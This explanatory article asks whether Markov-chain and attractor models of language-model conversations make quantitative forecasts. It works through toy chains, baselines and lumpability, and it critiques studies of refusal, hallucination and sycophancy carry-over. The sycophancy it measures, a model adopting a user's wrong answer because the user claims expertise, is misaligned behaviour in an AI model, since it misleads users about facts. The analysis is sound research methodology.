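# Do dynamical-systems models of language model conversations make quantitative predictions?

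## Markov chains, attractors and five grades of prediction

A dynamical-systems model is a rule for calculating a system's next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from its current one. Physicists write such rules for pendulums and ecologists write them for fish stocks. More recently, researchers have written them for conversations with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some treat a conversation as a Markov chain, a random process that moves between a few kinds of turn. Others treat it as a path that settles into an attractor, a state that conversations approach from many different openings and then do not leave.

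Long conversations show regularities that can be described in dynamical-systems terms. The best known is the "spiritual bliss" pattern, in which two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, talking only to each other, repeatedly moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. "Attractor" is a fair description of what happened in those transcripts. Describing existing transcripts is easy, however. The harder test of a dynamical model is whether it can make quantitative predictions about new conversations that are more accurate than a simple guess.

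### How a conversation grows

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The program then adds the next message to the transcript and starts again. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely token. "Greedy decoding" removes chance by always taking the most likely token. The network can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised version in which the oldest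 token drops out of a full window each time a new one enters.

A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so whatever makes turn 40 different from turn 1 must be in the transcript. It is therefore natural to think of the conversation as having a state, which is the description of it at one turn that a dynamical model uses to predict the next turn. The full transcript would be the ideal state, but nobody can tabulate probabilities for every possible transcript. Researchers therefore coarse-grain the transcript by replacing it with a label such as "refused" or a number such as a toxicity score, then look for a rule that connects one label or number to the next. This discards much of the information in the transcript, so two conversations labeled "refused" can continue quite differently.

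The data come from four kinds of set-up, including self-play, where two copies of one model talk to each other, and mixed-play, where two different models do. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran both as 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They used the regions where self-play debates finished, which they call "attractor-like basins", as a baseline for measuring how far a different partner moves a model away from those regions.

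In a transmission chain, each model call works from the text the previous call produced. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, told a model to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text written by a person. A fresh instance of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and the chain ran for 50 generations. They used 20 starting texts and six models, ran each combination five times, and scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Each call in a chain receives only the instruction and the latest text. In a dialogue, the model also receives the earlier turns, so a rule that works for transmission chains may not carry over to chat.

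The remaining set-up is a sequence of questions or agent steps. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions from existing test sets one after another, using greedy decoding and keeping its earlier answers in the transcript. An agent, a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and receiving the results, lengthens its transcript in much the same way. In both cases, half of the text comes from outside the model and can have its own patterns. Simhi and colleagues placed questions with similar meanings next to each other. In data ordered this way, a run of refusals could simply reflect a run of questions about poisons.

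### A chain with two states

A hypothetical model receives a long series of delicate questions and either refuses or answers each one. It refuses with probability 0.8 if it refused the previous question and 0.1 if it answered it.

| This turn | Next turn: refuses | Next turn: answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answers | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This table is a transition matrix, and the process is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the present one. This strong assumption implies that another refusal is no more likely after ten refusals in a row than after one.

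Write p(t) for the probability that the model refuses at turn t. A refusal at the next turn can follow a refusal or an answer, so

p(t+1) = 0.8·p(t) + 0.1·(1 − p(t)) = 0.1 + 0.7·p(t).

If a conversation opens with a refusal, p starts at 1 and falls to 0.8, 0.66, 0.56 and so on. If it opens with an answer, p starts at 0 and rises to 0.1, 0.17, 0.22 and so on. Both sequences approach one third, the only value that the equation leaves unchanged. In the long run, the chain therefore spends one third of its turns refusing and two thirds answering, and this split is called its stationary distribution. Run lengths give the same split. Runs of refusals last 5 turns on average (1/0.2) and runs of answers last 10 (1/0.1), so refusals fill 5 of every 15 turns.

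0.7 is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions. A transition matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1, which belongs to the stationary distribution. A two-state matrix has only one other, equal to the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus one (0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7). Each turn multiplies the remaining gap by this factor, so about half of the opening's influence is left after two turns and under 3% after ten. If the second eigenvalue is zero, the two rows of the matrix are identical and knowing the last turn doesn't help predict the next. Simhi and colleagues, who fit chains of this type to labelled answers, measure carryover by the sum of the two staying probabilities, where a sum of 1 means there is no carryover.

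Two extreme cases also complicate long-run forecasts. If both staying probabilities are 1, the second eigenvalue is also 1 and each conversation stays in the state where it began. The chain then has no single long-run share to forecast, because the share depends on the starting state. If both are 0, the eigenvalue is −1 and the model alternates between refusing and answering. It spends half of its time in each state, but the probability of refusal at a given turn does not converge.

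### A map with one variable

Many studies track a number instead of a label. Let x(t) be the hostility of a conversation at turn t on some numerical scale, and suppose that it obeys

x(t+1) = c + s·x(t),

where c and s are constants. A fixed point is a value that the rule returns unchanged. Setting x* = c + s·x* and solving gives x* = c/(1 − s), for any s other than 1. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the rule shows that the gap to it gets multiplied by s at every turn, which gives the full solution:

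x(t) = x* + sᵗ·(x(0) − x*).

With c = 2 and s = 0.8, the fixed point is 10. A conversation that opens at 30 goes to 26, 22.8 and 20.2, and one that opens at 0 goes to 2, 3.6 and 4.9. Both approach 10, which makes 10 an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here is the whole number line. The Santa Fe Institute compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point, in its glossary entry *basin of attraction*. The equation for refusals above is a map of the same kind, with c = 0.1, s = 0.7 and a limit of 0.1/0.3.

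The value of s determines how the conversation moves relative to the fixed point. Between 0 and 1, the conversation approaches the fixed point steadily. Between −1 and 0, it also approaches, but overshoots to alternate sides. At exactly −1, it alternates between x and c − x, which is a cycle, a set of values visited in a fixed order. At s = 1, there is no pull, and x grows by c each turn. When s is above 1 or below −1, the fixed point repels, and any conversation that does not start exactly on it moves further away each turn.

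A straight-line map has at most one attractor, so representing conversations that split between two endings requires a curved map, such as x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) − 0.5·x(t)³. This map has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. A conversation that starts at 0.1 moves through 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33 towards 1, and one that starts at −0.1 moves towards −1 in the same way. Zero is a fixed point but not an attractor, because any small push away from it grows. The mathematician Milnor's definition makes this distinction by requiring that a randomly chosen start have some positive chance of being drawn to an attractor. Someone who reports an attractor in language model conversations should therefore state which population of openings they sampled and what share of them reached it. An ending that takes one elaborate prompt to reach hardly qualifies. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a set of lecture notes on repeated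 maps, adds the requirement that the map carry an attracting set onto itself. This means that a conversation has to stay in the set after reaching it, which a transcript that stops at turn 20 may be too short to show.

Random sampling can be modelled by adding a random error to the first map at each turn. If the error has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3, conversations never settle at a single value. They vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3/√(1 − 0.8²), which is 5. For randomly sampled text, an attractor is a distribution like this one, and a forecast includes both its centre and its width.

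### Five grades of prediction

"The model predicts the data" can mean several things in this literature, some far easier to achieve than others. Suppose a team has recorded 40 conversations of 100 questions each and used them to estimate the refusal chain above. The team could then make five grades of prediction.

1. Fit to the same data. The team computes the stationary share of refusals, one third, and finds that about a third of the turns in its transcripts are refusals. This is close to arithmetic. In any long record a model enters the refusing state as often as it leaves it, give or take one, so a chain built by counting transitions will roughly reproduce the overall share even if the Markov assumption is badly wrong.

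2. New runs of the same kind. The team runs 100 fresh conversations with the same model, instructions and pool of questions. It forecasts that, of the conversations refusing at turn 5, 45% will be refusing at turn 10. This is the simplest held-out test, a comparison with data that played no part in the fitting. It catches a model that has learnt the accidents of one sample.

3. Later turns than those fitted. Having used turns 1 to 100, the team forecasts that a third of conversations will be refusing at turn 300, whatever happened at turn 1. A miss would suggest that the transition probabilities themselves shift as the transcript lengthens. Perez and colleagues made a real forecast of this grade. They estimated where their transmission chains would settle from the first 10 generations alone and compared the estimates with the texts at generation 50. They judged the match by looking at plots,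 which leaves its size unstated.

4. New conditions, such as another model, partner or prompt. One model's hostility settles at 10 in self-play and another's at 40, and the team forecasts that both will settle at 25 when they debate each other. A table of transition probabilities has nothing to offer here on its own. The team needs a further rule for how the numbers change with the partner, and it is the further rule that gets tested.

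5. The effect of an intervention. At turn 12 the team deletes a refusal from the transcript, writes an answer in its place and lets the conversation go on. Read causally, the chain implies that the chance of refusal at the next turn drops from 0.8 to 0.1. If it drops only to 0.7, the refusals mostly came in runs because the questions did, and the last label was a symptom of the topic.

A chain that fails the intervention test could still predict new runs and later turns well if questions kept arriving in the same pattern. Such a chain is enough for an operator who wants to know how many refusals to expect next month, even if it has no causal content. Someone trying to break up runs of bad behaviour needs a chain that also predicts the effects of intervening.

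### What a forecast has to beat

At any grade, a small error means little unless it is compared with the error of a null model, a simple account of the data with no dynamics in it. Three null models are enough for most purposes. The first always predicts the overall average. The second predicts that the next turn will have the same value as the current one. The third uses the base rate of the category. For example, if a language model refuses 95% of questions about explosives and 5% of questions about cooking, the topic predicts most refusals without any information about earlier turns.

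These are harder to beat than they look, even when the forecaster knows the model's parameters exactly. The noisy hostility map described earlier, with c = 2, s = 0.8 and a random error of 3, is an example. For conversations that have already settled into the cloud around 10, the typical errors (root mean square) are as follows.

| Turns ahead | The true map | Last value carried forward | Overall average |
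|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

One turn ahead, the correct model improves on carrying the last value forward by about 5%. Ten turns ahead, it is barely better than predicting the overall average. It does best around three turns ahead, where it beats both baselines by about 13% or more. A model with estimated constants would do worse. The map is more useful when conversations open far from 10, because it can then forecast their approach to 10. A study that compared its model only with the overall average, and only one turn ahead, would report an error of 3.0 against 5.0 and look very successful.

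The choice of score also matters. For numbers, average error is usually enough. The share of correct guesses, the obvious score for labels, can't distinguish the refusal chain from carrying the last value forward. The chain's most likely next state is always the present one, so both methods make the same guesses and are right 87% of the time. The log score, which does distinguish them, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. A refusal forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the refusal happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The chain averages 0.38 per turn, compared with 0.64 for a constant refusal forecast of one third. A forecast of certainty that turns out wrong scores infinity, as happens at the first change of state when the last value is carried forward as a certainty.

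A model should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the turns to which it gives an 80% chance of refusal are refusals. This check is necessary but weak, because a model can pass it without distinguishing between turns. If a third of all turns are refusals, a model that gives every turn a one-third chance of refusal is perfectly calibrated.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is easily mistaken for an attractor. When two measurements agree only imperfectly, the cases that were extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. For example, if a thousand people take a quiz of 20 true-or-false questions in a language none of them can read, the best twenty or so will get about 15 right. On a second quiz, those twenty will average about 10. Their scores drop because the first ones were high by luck, not because anything pulled them back.

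Now suppose that each conversation has a constant level of hostility. The levels differ between conversations with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the software that grades each turn adds random errors with a standard deviation of 3. An analyst who fits a straight line predicting each score from the previous one will get a slope s of 16/25, or 0.64 (the variance of the true levels divided by the total variance). The intercept c is 3.6, so the formula c/(1 − s) gives a fixed point at 10. The fitted line therefore implies that conversations close 36% of their distance from an attractor at 10 every turn, even though their true levels of hostility never change.

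Fresh runs reveal the mistake only if the forecasts reach more than one turn ahead. For conversations that first score 20, the fitted map correctly predicts an average of 16.4 at the next turn. It then predicts 14.1 at the second turn after the start, 12.6 at the third and 11.1 at the fifth, while the real average stays at 16.4.

### One conversation or many

Because the program samples the language model's tokens, the same opening can lead to a different conversation on each run, called a rollout. A dynamical model can therefore predict single rollouts poorly but the spread of outcomes over many rollouts very well. Someone who knows only the first turn of the refusal chain can guess its state at turn 50 with at most two-thirds accuracy, yet out of 1,000 such conversations, 333 will be refusing at that turn, give or take about 15. Under greedy decoding, the same questions produce the same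 answers, so the spread in the data of Simhi and colleagues comes from which questions each conversation contained.

A forecast of a distribution also has to get its shape right, because a forecast with the correct average can still be badly wrong. Perez and colleagues found that the positivity of texts clustered around two separate values when the chains ran on two of the Llama 3 models. A linear map fitted to such chains has a single fixed point, which can fall between the two clusters, where few texts finish. Cycles cause the same problem, because a score that alternates between 0 and 20 averages 10 but never equals 10.

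## Why every language model is a Markov chain, and how little that predicts

The refusal chain has two states because someone chose two labels, and real refusals may not satisfy its Markov assumption. In 2024, Zekri and colleagues avoided the need for such an assumption by treating the entire contents of the context window as the state. Those contents alone determine the probabilities for the next token. Because the vocabulary and the window are both finite, there are finitely many possible states. Any language model of this kind is therefore a finite-state Markov chain, regardless of its training or what it writes about.

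In March 2023, Nardo's online essay *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* described OpenAI's GPT models as a random walk over "page-states", one for each possible full context window. Zekri and colleagues later added formal proofs, a rate of convergence and an experiment.

### Counting the states

A model with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens has 14 states, which are the 2 texts of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three. The text 01 can become 010 or 011. The text 011 already fills the window, so a new token pushes out the oldest one and gives 110 or 111. Every state has two successors, so only 28 of the 196 entries in the transition matrix are above zero.

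With T tokens in the vocabulary and a window of K tokens, the number of states is

T + T² + … + Tᴷ = T(Tᴷ − 1)/(T − 1).

| | Vocabulary (T) | Window (K) | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| GPT-3, released in 2020 | 50,257 | 2,048 | about 10⁹⁶²⁸ |
| Hypothetical model with a long window | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | a number with 5.3 million digits |

Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's transition matrix has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training data. The only practical way to get a row of the matrix is to give the language model the corresponding text and read off the probabilities. The matrix is the language model in another notation, so writing it down adds no predictions to those the model already gives.

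### The convergence bound

A Markov chain becomes more useful for forecasting if it forgets its start quickly, because a forecaster then needs only the stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues proved that their chain has exactly one such distribution, π, and that for any number of tokens n from K upwards,

|Qⁿ(i, j) − π(j)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here Qⁿ(i, j) is the probability that text i has turned into text j after n more tokens, and π(j) is the long-run share of time the chain spends at text j. The term ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down, which is the number of full windows the model has written, and ε is the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, that the first turns into the second in exactly K tokens, the number needed to replace the whole window.

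The bound is loose even for a tiny model. If a model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token window chooses every token by a fair coin toss, each of the eight full windows has probability 1/8 after three tokens, whatever the starting text. ε is therefore 1/8, and the bound after 30 tokens is still 0.75⁹, or about 0.075, although the true gap is zero.

The bound is practically useless for models of realistic size. From any full window, the probabilities of all Tᴷ possible next windows add up to 1, so the smallest of them, and therefore ε, is at most 1/Tᴷ. For GPT-3, that limit is about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the bound doesn't fall to one half until the model has written more than 10⁹⁶³⁰ tokens. Zekri and colleagues plotted the bound for three real language models, but they set ε to 10⁻⁶ by hand. Even with that value, a model with GPT-3's window would have to write about 700 million tokens before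 the bound fell to one half.

The guarantee also covers only one pair of texts at a time. Most values of π(j) are far too small to matter individually, and almost any two numbers that small are within 0.01 of each other.

Some common settings remove the guarantee. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats models that look only at the last few tokens as chains on short contexts, and gives two conditions for a unique stationary distribution: every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. Ordinary sampling meets both once the window is full, because every token has some chance of coming next. Greedy decoding gives every token but one zero probability, so ε is zero and the bound stays at 1. The model is still a Markov chain, but different prompts can lead it into different loops.

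### Temperature and the 14-state experiment

Zekri and colleagues could do the whole calculation for the toy model. They trained a small GPT-like network on a string of 40 binary digits, in which each digit is 0 if the previous three have an even sum and 1 otherwise. They then prompted the network with every possible text of one to three digits to get all 14 rows of its transition matrix. Multiplying the matrix by itself 100,000 times gave the stationary distribution, which was close to uniform over the three-digit windows that occur in the training string.

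They then varied the temperature. The chain took 300 tokens to converge at a temperature of 1 and 30 tokens at 2. At 0.2, it had not converged after a million tokens.

The training rule suggests why. It links the eight full windows into four closed loops: 000 repeats, 111 repeats, 010 alternates with 101, and 001 leads through 011, 110 and 100 back to 001. A network that followed the rule exactly would stay forever in the loop containing its starting window. A wrong digit always moves the text to another loop, but a low temperature makes wrong digits rare.

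Zekri and colleagues link language models' tendency to repeat themselves to the stationary distribution, suggesting that a model that reaches this distribution should fall into a deterministic loop. This doesn't follow, because a chain keeps moving at random after it reaches its stationary distribution. Their temperature results also count against the suggestion, since the chain stays furthest from its stationary distribution at the low setting, where loops are hardest to leave.

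Nardo's account of repetition is more convincing. If a window contains 2,048 zeros, the next token is almost certainly another zero, and adding it while dropping the oldest leaves the window unchanged. A window filled with "the dog and the dog and" similarly cycles through three states. The chain will eventually leave these traps, though perhaps only after an enormous time. Nardo also argues that a longer window makes them harder to leave, because more of the text supports the pattern, but gives no testable rate.

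Later work has analyzed traps of this kind further. Sana and Wolf (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied a chain that repeatedly blanks out one token in a text of fixed length n and uses a fill-in-the-blank model to draw a replacement. They proved that at high temperature, if tokens influence one another only weakly, the time until the starting text has little influence grows no faster than n log n. At low temperature, under a different condition, the time needed to escape from a "semantic basin" grows exponentially. In their experiments, the chain also switched from fast to slow as they changed the temperature and the length. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the theory of chains with long-lived traps to models that reason step by step.

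### Why ordinary conversations never repeat a state

Sana and Wolf's texts have a fixed length, so the same text can come up again. A chat transcript grows with each token until the window is full, so no state can occur twice before then. A state that the chain can never re-enter is transient and has probability zero in the stationary distribution. In the toy chain, the six texts of length one and two are transient.

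Most conversations end while still in this transient part of the chain. A chat of 20 turns with 200 tokens a turn comes to 4,000 tokens, about 3% of a 128,000-token window. Every state it passes through has a stationary probability of zero, so the long-run distribution can't be used to forecast turn 10 or turn 20. The user's messages aren't drawn from the model's probabilities, so the theorem extends to a two-sided conversation only if the other side also follows a fixed rule with a finite state, as a second language model does in self-play.

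Once the window is full, the chain can return to an earlier state, but it rarely does. In a chain running at its stationary distribution, the expected wait until the present state recurs equals the number of states that can recur. For GPT-3 this is about 10⁹⁶²⁸ tokens. This is an average over states, and the wait varies hugely between them. A window of zeros, for example, will probably recur at the next token.

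The finite-state argument is stronger when the state has a fixed size. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) uses it to prove that an optimisation procedure converges. The procedure's state is a table of candidate actions, which the language model receives as examples in its prompt. Because the table has a fixed size and its values are written to a fixed number of digits, the same table can occur more than once.

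No conversation could refute the theorem of Zekri and colleagues, because it follows from how the program works and ordinary sampling gives every possible transcript a positive probability. The theorem would hold whether a model drifted steadily towards hostility or never drifted at all.

### From transcripts to labels

Researchers have to use smaller states to get ones that recur. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) approximates a language model by a chain on single tokens, but acknowledges that in practice the next token depends on many earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes that a model's output follows a Markov process with a stationary distribution.

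*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) calls text generation a "textbook non-Markov process" because each token depends on the full history. This is consistent with Zekri and colleagues, who made that history the state. The 2025 paper then defines its own Markov state by grouping histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. It shows that such a grouping exists, but finding the groups for a trained model takes numerical work.

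A label such as "refused" also groups histories, but the labels are not guaranteed to form a Markov chain. They do so exactly when, for every pair of labels A and B, all the full states labelled A have the same total probability of moving to a state labelled B. A chain that meets this condition is called "lumpable" for those labels. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates the condition from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell.

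Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz. The chance of sun tomorrow is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so rain and snow can share the label "bad weather". Sun and rain can't share a label, because the chance of snow tomorrow is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain.

Now suppose that a model's refusals are of two kinds, firm and hesitant, and that the full process is this three-state chain.

| This turn | Next: answers | Next: firm refusal | Next: hesitant refusal |
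|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Firm refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hesitant refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a researcher records each reply only as "refused" or "answered". The condition fails, because the probability that an answer comes next is 0.1 after a firm refusal and 0.5 after a hesitant one.

When a refusal follows an answer, it is equally likely to be of either kind. The chance that the model refuses again is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it does, the chance that the refusals are the firm kind rises to 64% (0.45 / 0.70), and the chance of a third refusal is 0.76. After three refusals in a row the chance of another is 0.81, and after ten it is 0.90. The chance of another refusal depends on earlier labels as well as the current one, even though the full process depends only on its present state, because a longer run makes it more likely that the refusals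 are the firm kind.

Looking back a fixed number of turns doesn't completely solve the problem, because the probability keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it, and so every extra refusal changes the forecast slightly. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) gives an example that fails for the same reason, with two states that share a label and can each repeat, but at different rates.

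A researcher who ignored all this and fitted a two-state chain to a very long record would estimate a 0.83 probability that a refusal is followed by another refusal, and a 0.80 probability that an answer is followed by another answer. The fitted chain would give the correct share of refusals (55%) and the correct average length of a refusal run (6 turns). But it would predict that 2.6% of refusal runs last more than 20 turns, when the true figure is 6.1%, so an operator who used it to plan for users facing repeated refusals would expect fewer than half of the real cases.

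Lumpability is rare among Markov chains. Geiger and Temmel cite a proof that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense", which implies that an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can destroy lumpability. The condition is especially demanding for conversations, because a refusal would have to lead to another refusal exactly as often at turn 2 as at turn 200, and exactly as often when the request is about poisons as when it is about a celebrity's address. Some chains meet a weaker condition, in which the labels are Markov only if the chain starts from its stationary distribution. This is little help for conversations, because they start from short openings that have zero probability under that distribution.

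An approximate match may still be good enough for forecasting, and Atay and colleagues give a way to measure the mismatch. They start with a forecast based on the present label and compare how much it improves when the full state is added with how much it improves when only the earlier labels are added. The earlier labels can never add more than the full state. If they improve the forecast, the present label omits information in the transcript that matters for the next turn. It can omit a good deal of such information even when the earlier labels don't improve the forecast.

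The claim that refusals form a Markov chain is therefore a separate, empirical one, and the theorem about full windows doesn't support it. The claim can be false for one model and nearly true for another. Simhi and colleagues found that labels from two and three turns back still had some effect in their data.

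## Markov chains fitted to labelled turns

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi et al.) fitted two-state chains to three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, using two question sets for each of three behaviours. The hallucination sets were trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The refusal sets were SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, which contain requests that a cautious model might turn down. In the sycophancy sets, the user proposed an answer to a trivia question, either a correct one with apologies (S-pos) or a wrong one with a claim of expertise (S-neg). The model counted as sycophantic if it followed the user's tone rather than the facts.

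Each model had 100 conversations of 20 turns on each set. Software labelled the replies by matching words, such as "I cannot" for a refusal. In a hand check of 900 replies, 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

Simhi and colleagues measure carry-over by adding the two staying probabilities, which gives the trace of the transition matrix. Subtracting 1 from this sum gives the second eigenvalue, which is also the correlation between one label and the next once the two-state chain has reached its stationary distribution.

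Averaged over the three models, the trace ranged from 1.12 on TriviaQA to 1.59 on Do-Not-Answer. On SORRY-Bench it was 1.57, the sum of the share of refusals followed by another refusal (0.90) and the share of answers followed by another answer (0.67). The traces for two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four sets without refusals. Each figure is based on at most 1,900 transitions, so sampling error alone is about 0.02, and the lowest of these traces are indistinguishable from 1, the value for no carry-over between turns.

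The trace also correlates with a measurement inside the networks. Simhi and colleagues averaged the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to the next token) over replies that showed the behaviour and over replies that did not, then measured the angle between the two averages. Refusals had the widest angles, from 34 to 67 degrees, and hallucinations the narrowest, from 6 to 14. Across the 18 pairs of model and question set, the rank correlation between angle and trace was 0.78. Both measures came from the same conversations. Simhi and colleagues did not try to forecast the trace of a new model from its angle before counting any transitions.

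### Why the long-run share is no test

A chain built by counting transitions reproduces the overall share of refusals whether or not the labels form a Markov chain. The algebra behind this is short. Suppose that a record contains N_R refusals and N_A answers, and that the model switched from refusing to answering r times and from answering to refusing a times. The fitted chance of leaving refusal is r/N_R, the fitted chance of leaving answering is a/N_A, and the stationary share of refusals is

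(a/N_A) / (a/N_A + r/N_R).

Within one conversation, r and a differ by at most one. When they are equal, they cancel and leave N_R/(N_R + N_A), the observed share of refusals.

The published figures behave accordingly. The average staying probabilities on SORRY-Bench imply a stationary refusal share of 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 0.77, and the observed share was 0.73. On S-neg, they imply 0.13, and the observed share of sycophantic replies was also 0.13. (The small gap on SORRY-Bench is unsurprising, because the published probabilities are averages over three models.)

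The cancellation fails when the conversations share a trend. If many more conversations start in answering and end in refusing than the reverse, then a exceeds r across the whole collection, and the stationary share moves away from the observed one. The stationary share is then a forecast of where the trend will stop. This happens in two studies discussed below.

### Carry-over, or similar questions in a row

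A trace above 1 shows that equal labels cluster, but not why. They can cluster even when earlier replies have no effect on later ones. Suppose that half of all conversations are about weapons, and the model refuses each question in them with probability 0.9. The other half are about medicines, and it refuses each question in those with probability 0.5. Within a conversation, each reply is independent of the one before.

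An analyst who pools these conversations finds refusals in 70% of turns. Two refusals in a row make up (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53% of adjacent pairs, so the estimated chance that a refusal follows a refusal is 0.53/0.70 = 0.76. Two answers in a row make up (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 13% of pairs, so the estimated chance that an answer follows an answer is 0.13/0.30 = 0.43. The trace of the fitted transition matrix is therefore 1.19, which the analyst could mistake for a modest carry-over effect, larger than the effect in either trivia set.

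More extreme mixtures give larger traces. If the model refuses on 95% of turns in 71% of conversations and on 20% of turns in the rest, the overall refusal share is 73% and the trace is 1.59, close to the real results for refusals.

The similarity ordering makes this a serious alternative explanation. Simhi and colleagues arranged their questions in one long sequence, following each question with the most similar unused one, and then cut the sequence into conversations. Each conversation therefore covers a group of similar topics, and a model probably refuses questions about some groups more often than others.

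The two explanations predict different correlations as the gap between turns grows. In a two-state Markov chain, the correlation between labels k turns apart is the transition matrix's second eigenvalue to the power k. In the mixture, the correlation is the same at every gap, because a refusal at turn 3 is evidence about the conversation's topic, which affects turn 4 and turn 20 equally.

| Turns apart | Correlation in the Markov chain | Correlation in the mixture |
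|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.19 |

A hundred conversations of 20 turns contain 1,800 pairs of labels two turns apart, which is plenty to tell 0.04 from 0.19.

Simhi and colleagues did not report these correlations, but they ran a related test of Markov order, the number of past turns that the next label depends on. They compared the chance of the behaviour after k consecutive turns with it to the chance after one turn without it followed by k − 1 turns with it. In a first-order chain, this difference is zero for every k above 1. In the weapons-and-medicines mixture, it would be 0.19, 0.20 and 0.18 for k = 1, 2 and 3, because each further refusal is more evidence about the kind of conversation. The measured differences dropped sharply after k = 1 but stayed positive at 2 and 3.

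The sharp drop rules out a mixture in which every conversation keeps one fixed rate, and the remainder counts against a pure first-order chain. But a gradually shifting topic would produce the same pattern, and ordering the questions by similarity creates such shifts because it makes neighbouring questions more alike than questions three places apart. Labelling errors would also add some apparent memory, because an earlier label helps to correct a later one that is wrong.

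Their second-order test is weaker than it looks. It measures the average gain in the fitted probability of the label that occurred when the history grows by one turn. Apart from small edge effects, this average can't be negative on the data used to fit the frequencies, because a longer history divides the cases into finer groups, which never worsens the fit. Even coin tosses would therefore give positive values at two and three turns back. The test would be informative if it scored conversations that weren't used to estimate the frequencies.

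### Changing the questions

Simhi and colleagues ran two further experiments that test the rival explanation. In one, they shuffled the questions before dividing them into conversations. In the other, which they ran only on Llama, they took a pool of 200 questions and compared replies to the same question after a reply that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't.

| Question set | Trace, similar questions together | Trace, shuffled questions | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
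|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| S-pos | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| S-neg | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling the questions removed about five-sixths of the traces' average excess over 1. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. They may be right, but shuffling also breaks up the blocks of questions that a model tends to refuse, which would have sharply lowered the traces even if earlier replies had no effect. The angles inside the networks hardly changed. Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench was 67 degrees when similar questions were grouped together and 69 degrees when they were shuffled, so a wide angle is evidently not enough to keep a model refusing.

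Simhi and colleagues also tried conversations that alternated between two topics, and the link between angle and trace disappeared there too. They took this as evidence that the latest turn is important. The alternating design could also have shown whether the runs come from topics or from carry-over from the last reply, but they reported results only for adjacent turns. If topics cause the runs, labels two turns apart, which share a topic, should still agree strongly while adjacent labels do not. If carry-over causes them, agreement should be weaker at two turns than at one.

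The same-question control is the strongest evidence in the study, because the wording of the question cannot explain a difference in the replies. The last column of the table adds the two staying probabilities from that control. The sums are all above 1, but for refusals, the behaviour with the most impressive traces, they are only 1.17 and 1.05. The sums for sycophancy are higher, at 1.20 and 1.13. These figures are only roughly comparable with the first column, which averages three models. The control is also not an intervention, because the study did not replace the previous reply while keeping everything else the same. Conversations in which the model had just refused could therefore also have differed in their earlier questions.

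Conversation history certainly has some effect on the replies. Under greedy decoding, two different replies to an identical question must result from differences in the preceding text. When Llama was asked a question more than once in the topically ordered conversations, its replies had mixed labels for 10% of the repeated questions on SORRY-Bench, 16% on Do-Not-Answer and 33% on S-pos. It is unclear how much of this effect comes through the last label, which is the only influence of history that a two-state chain represents.

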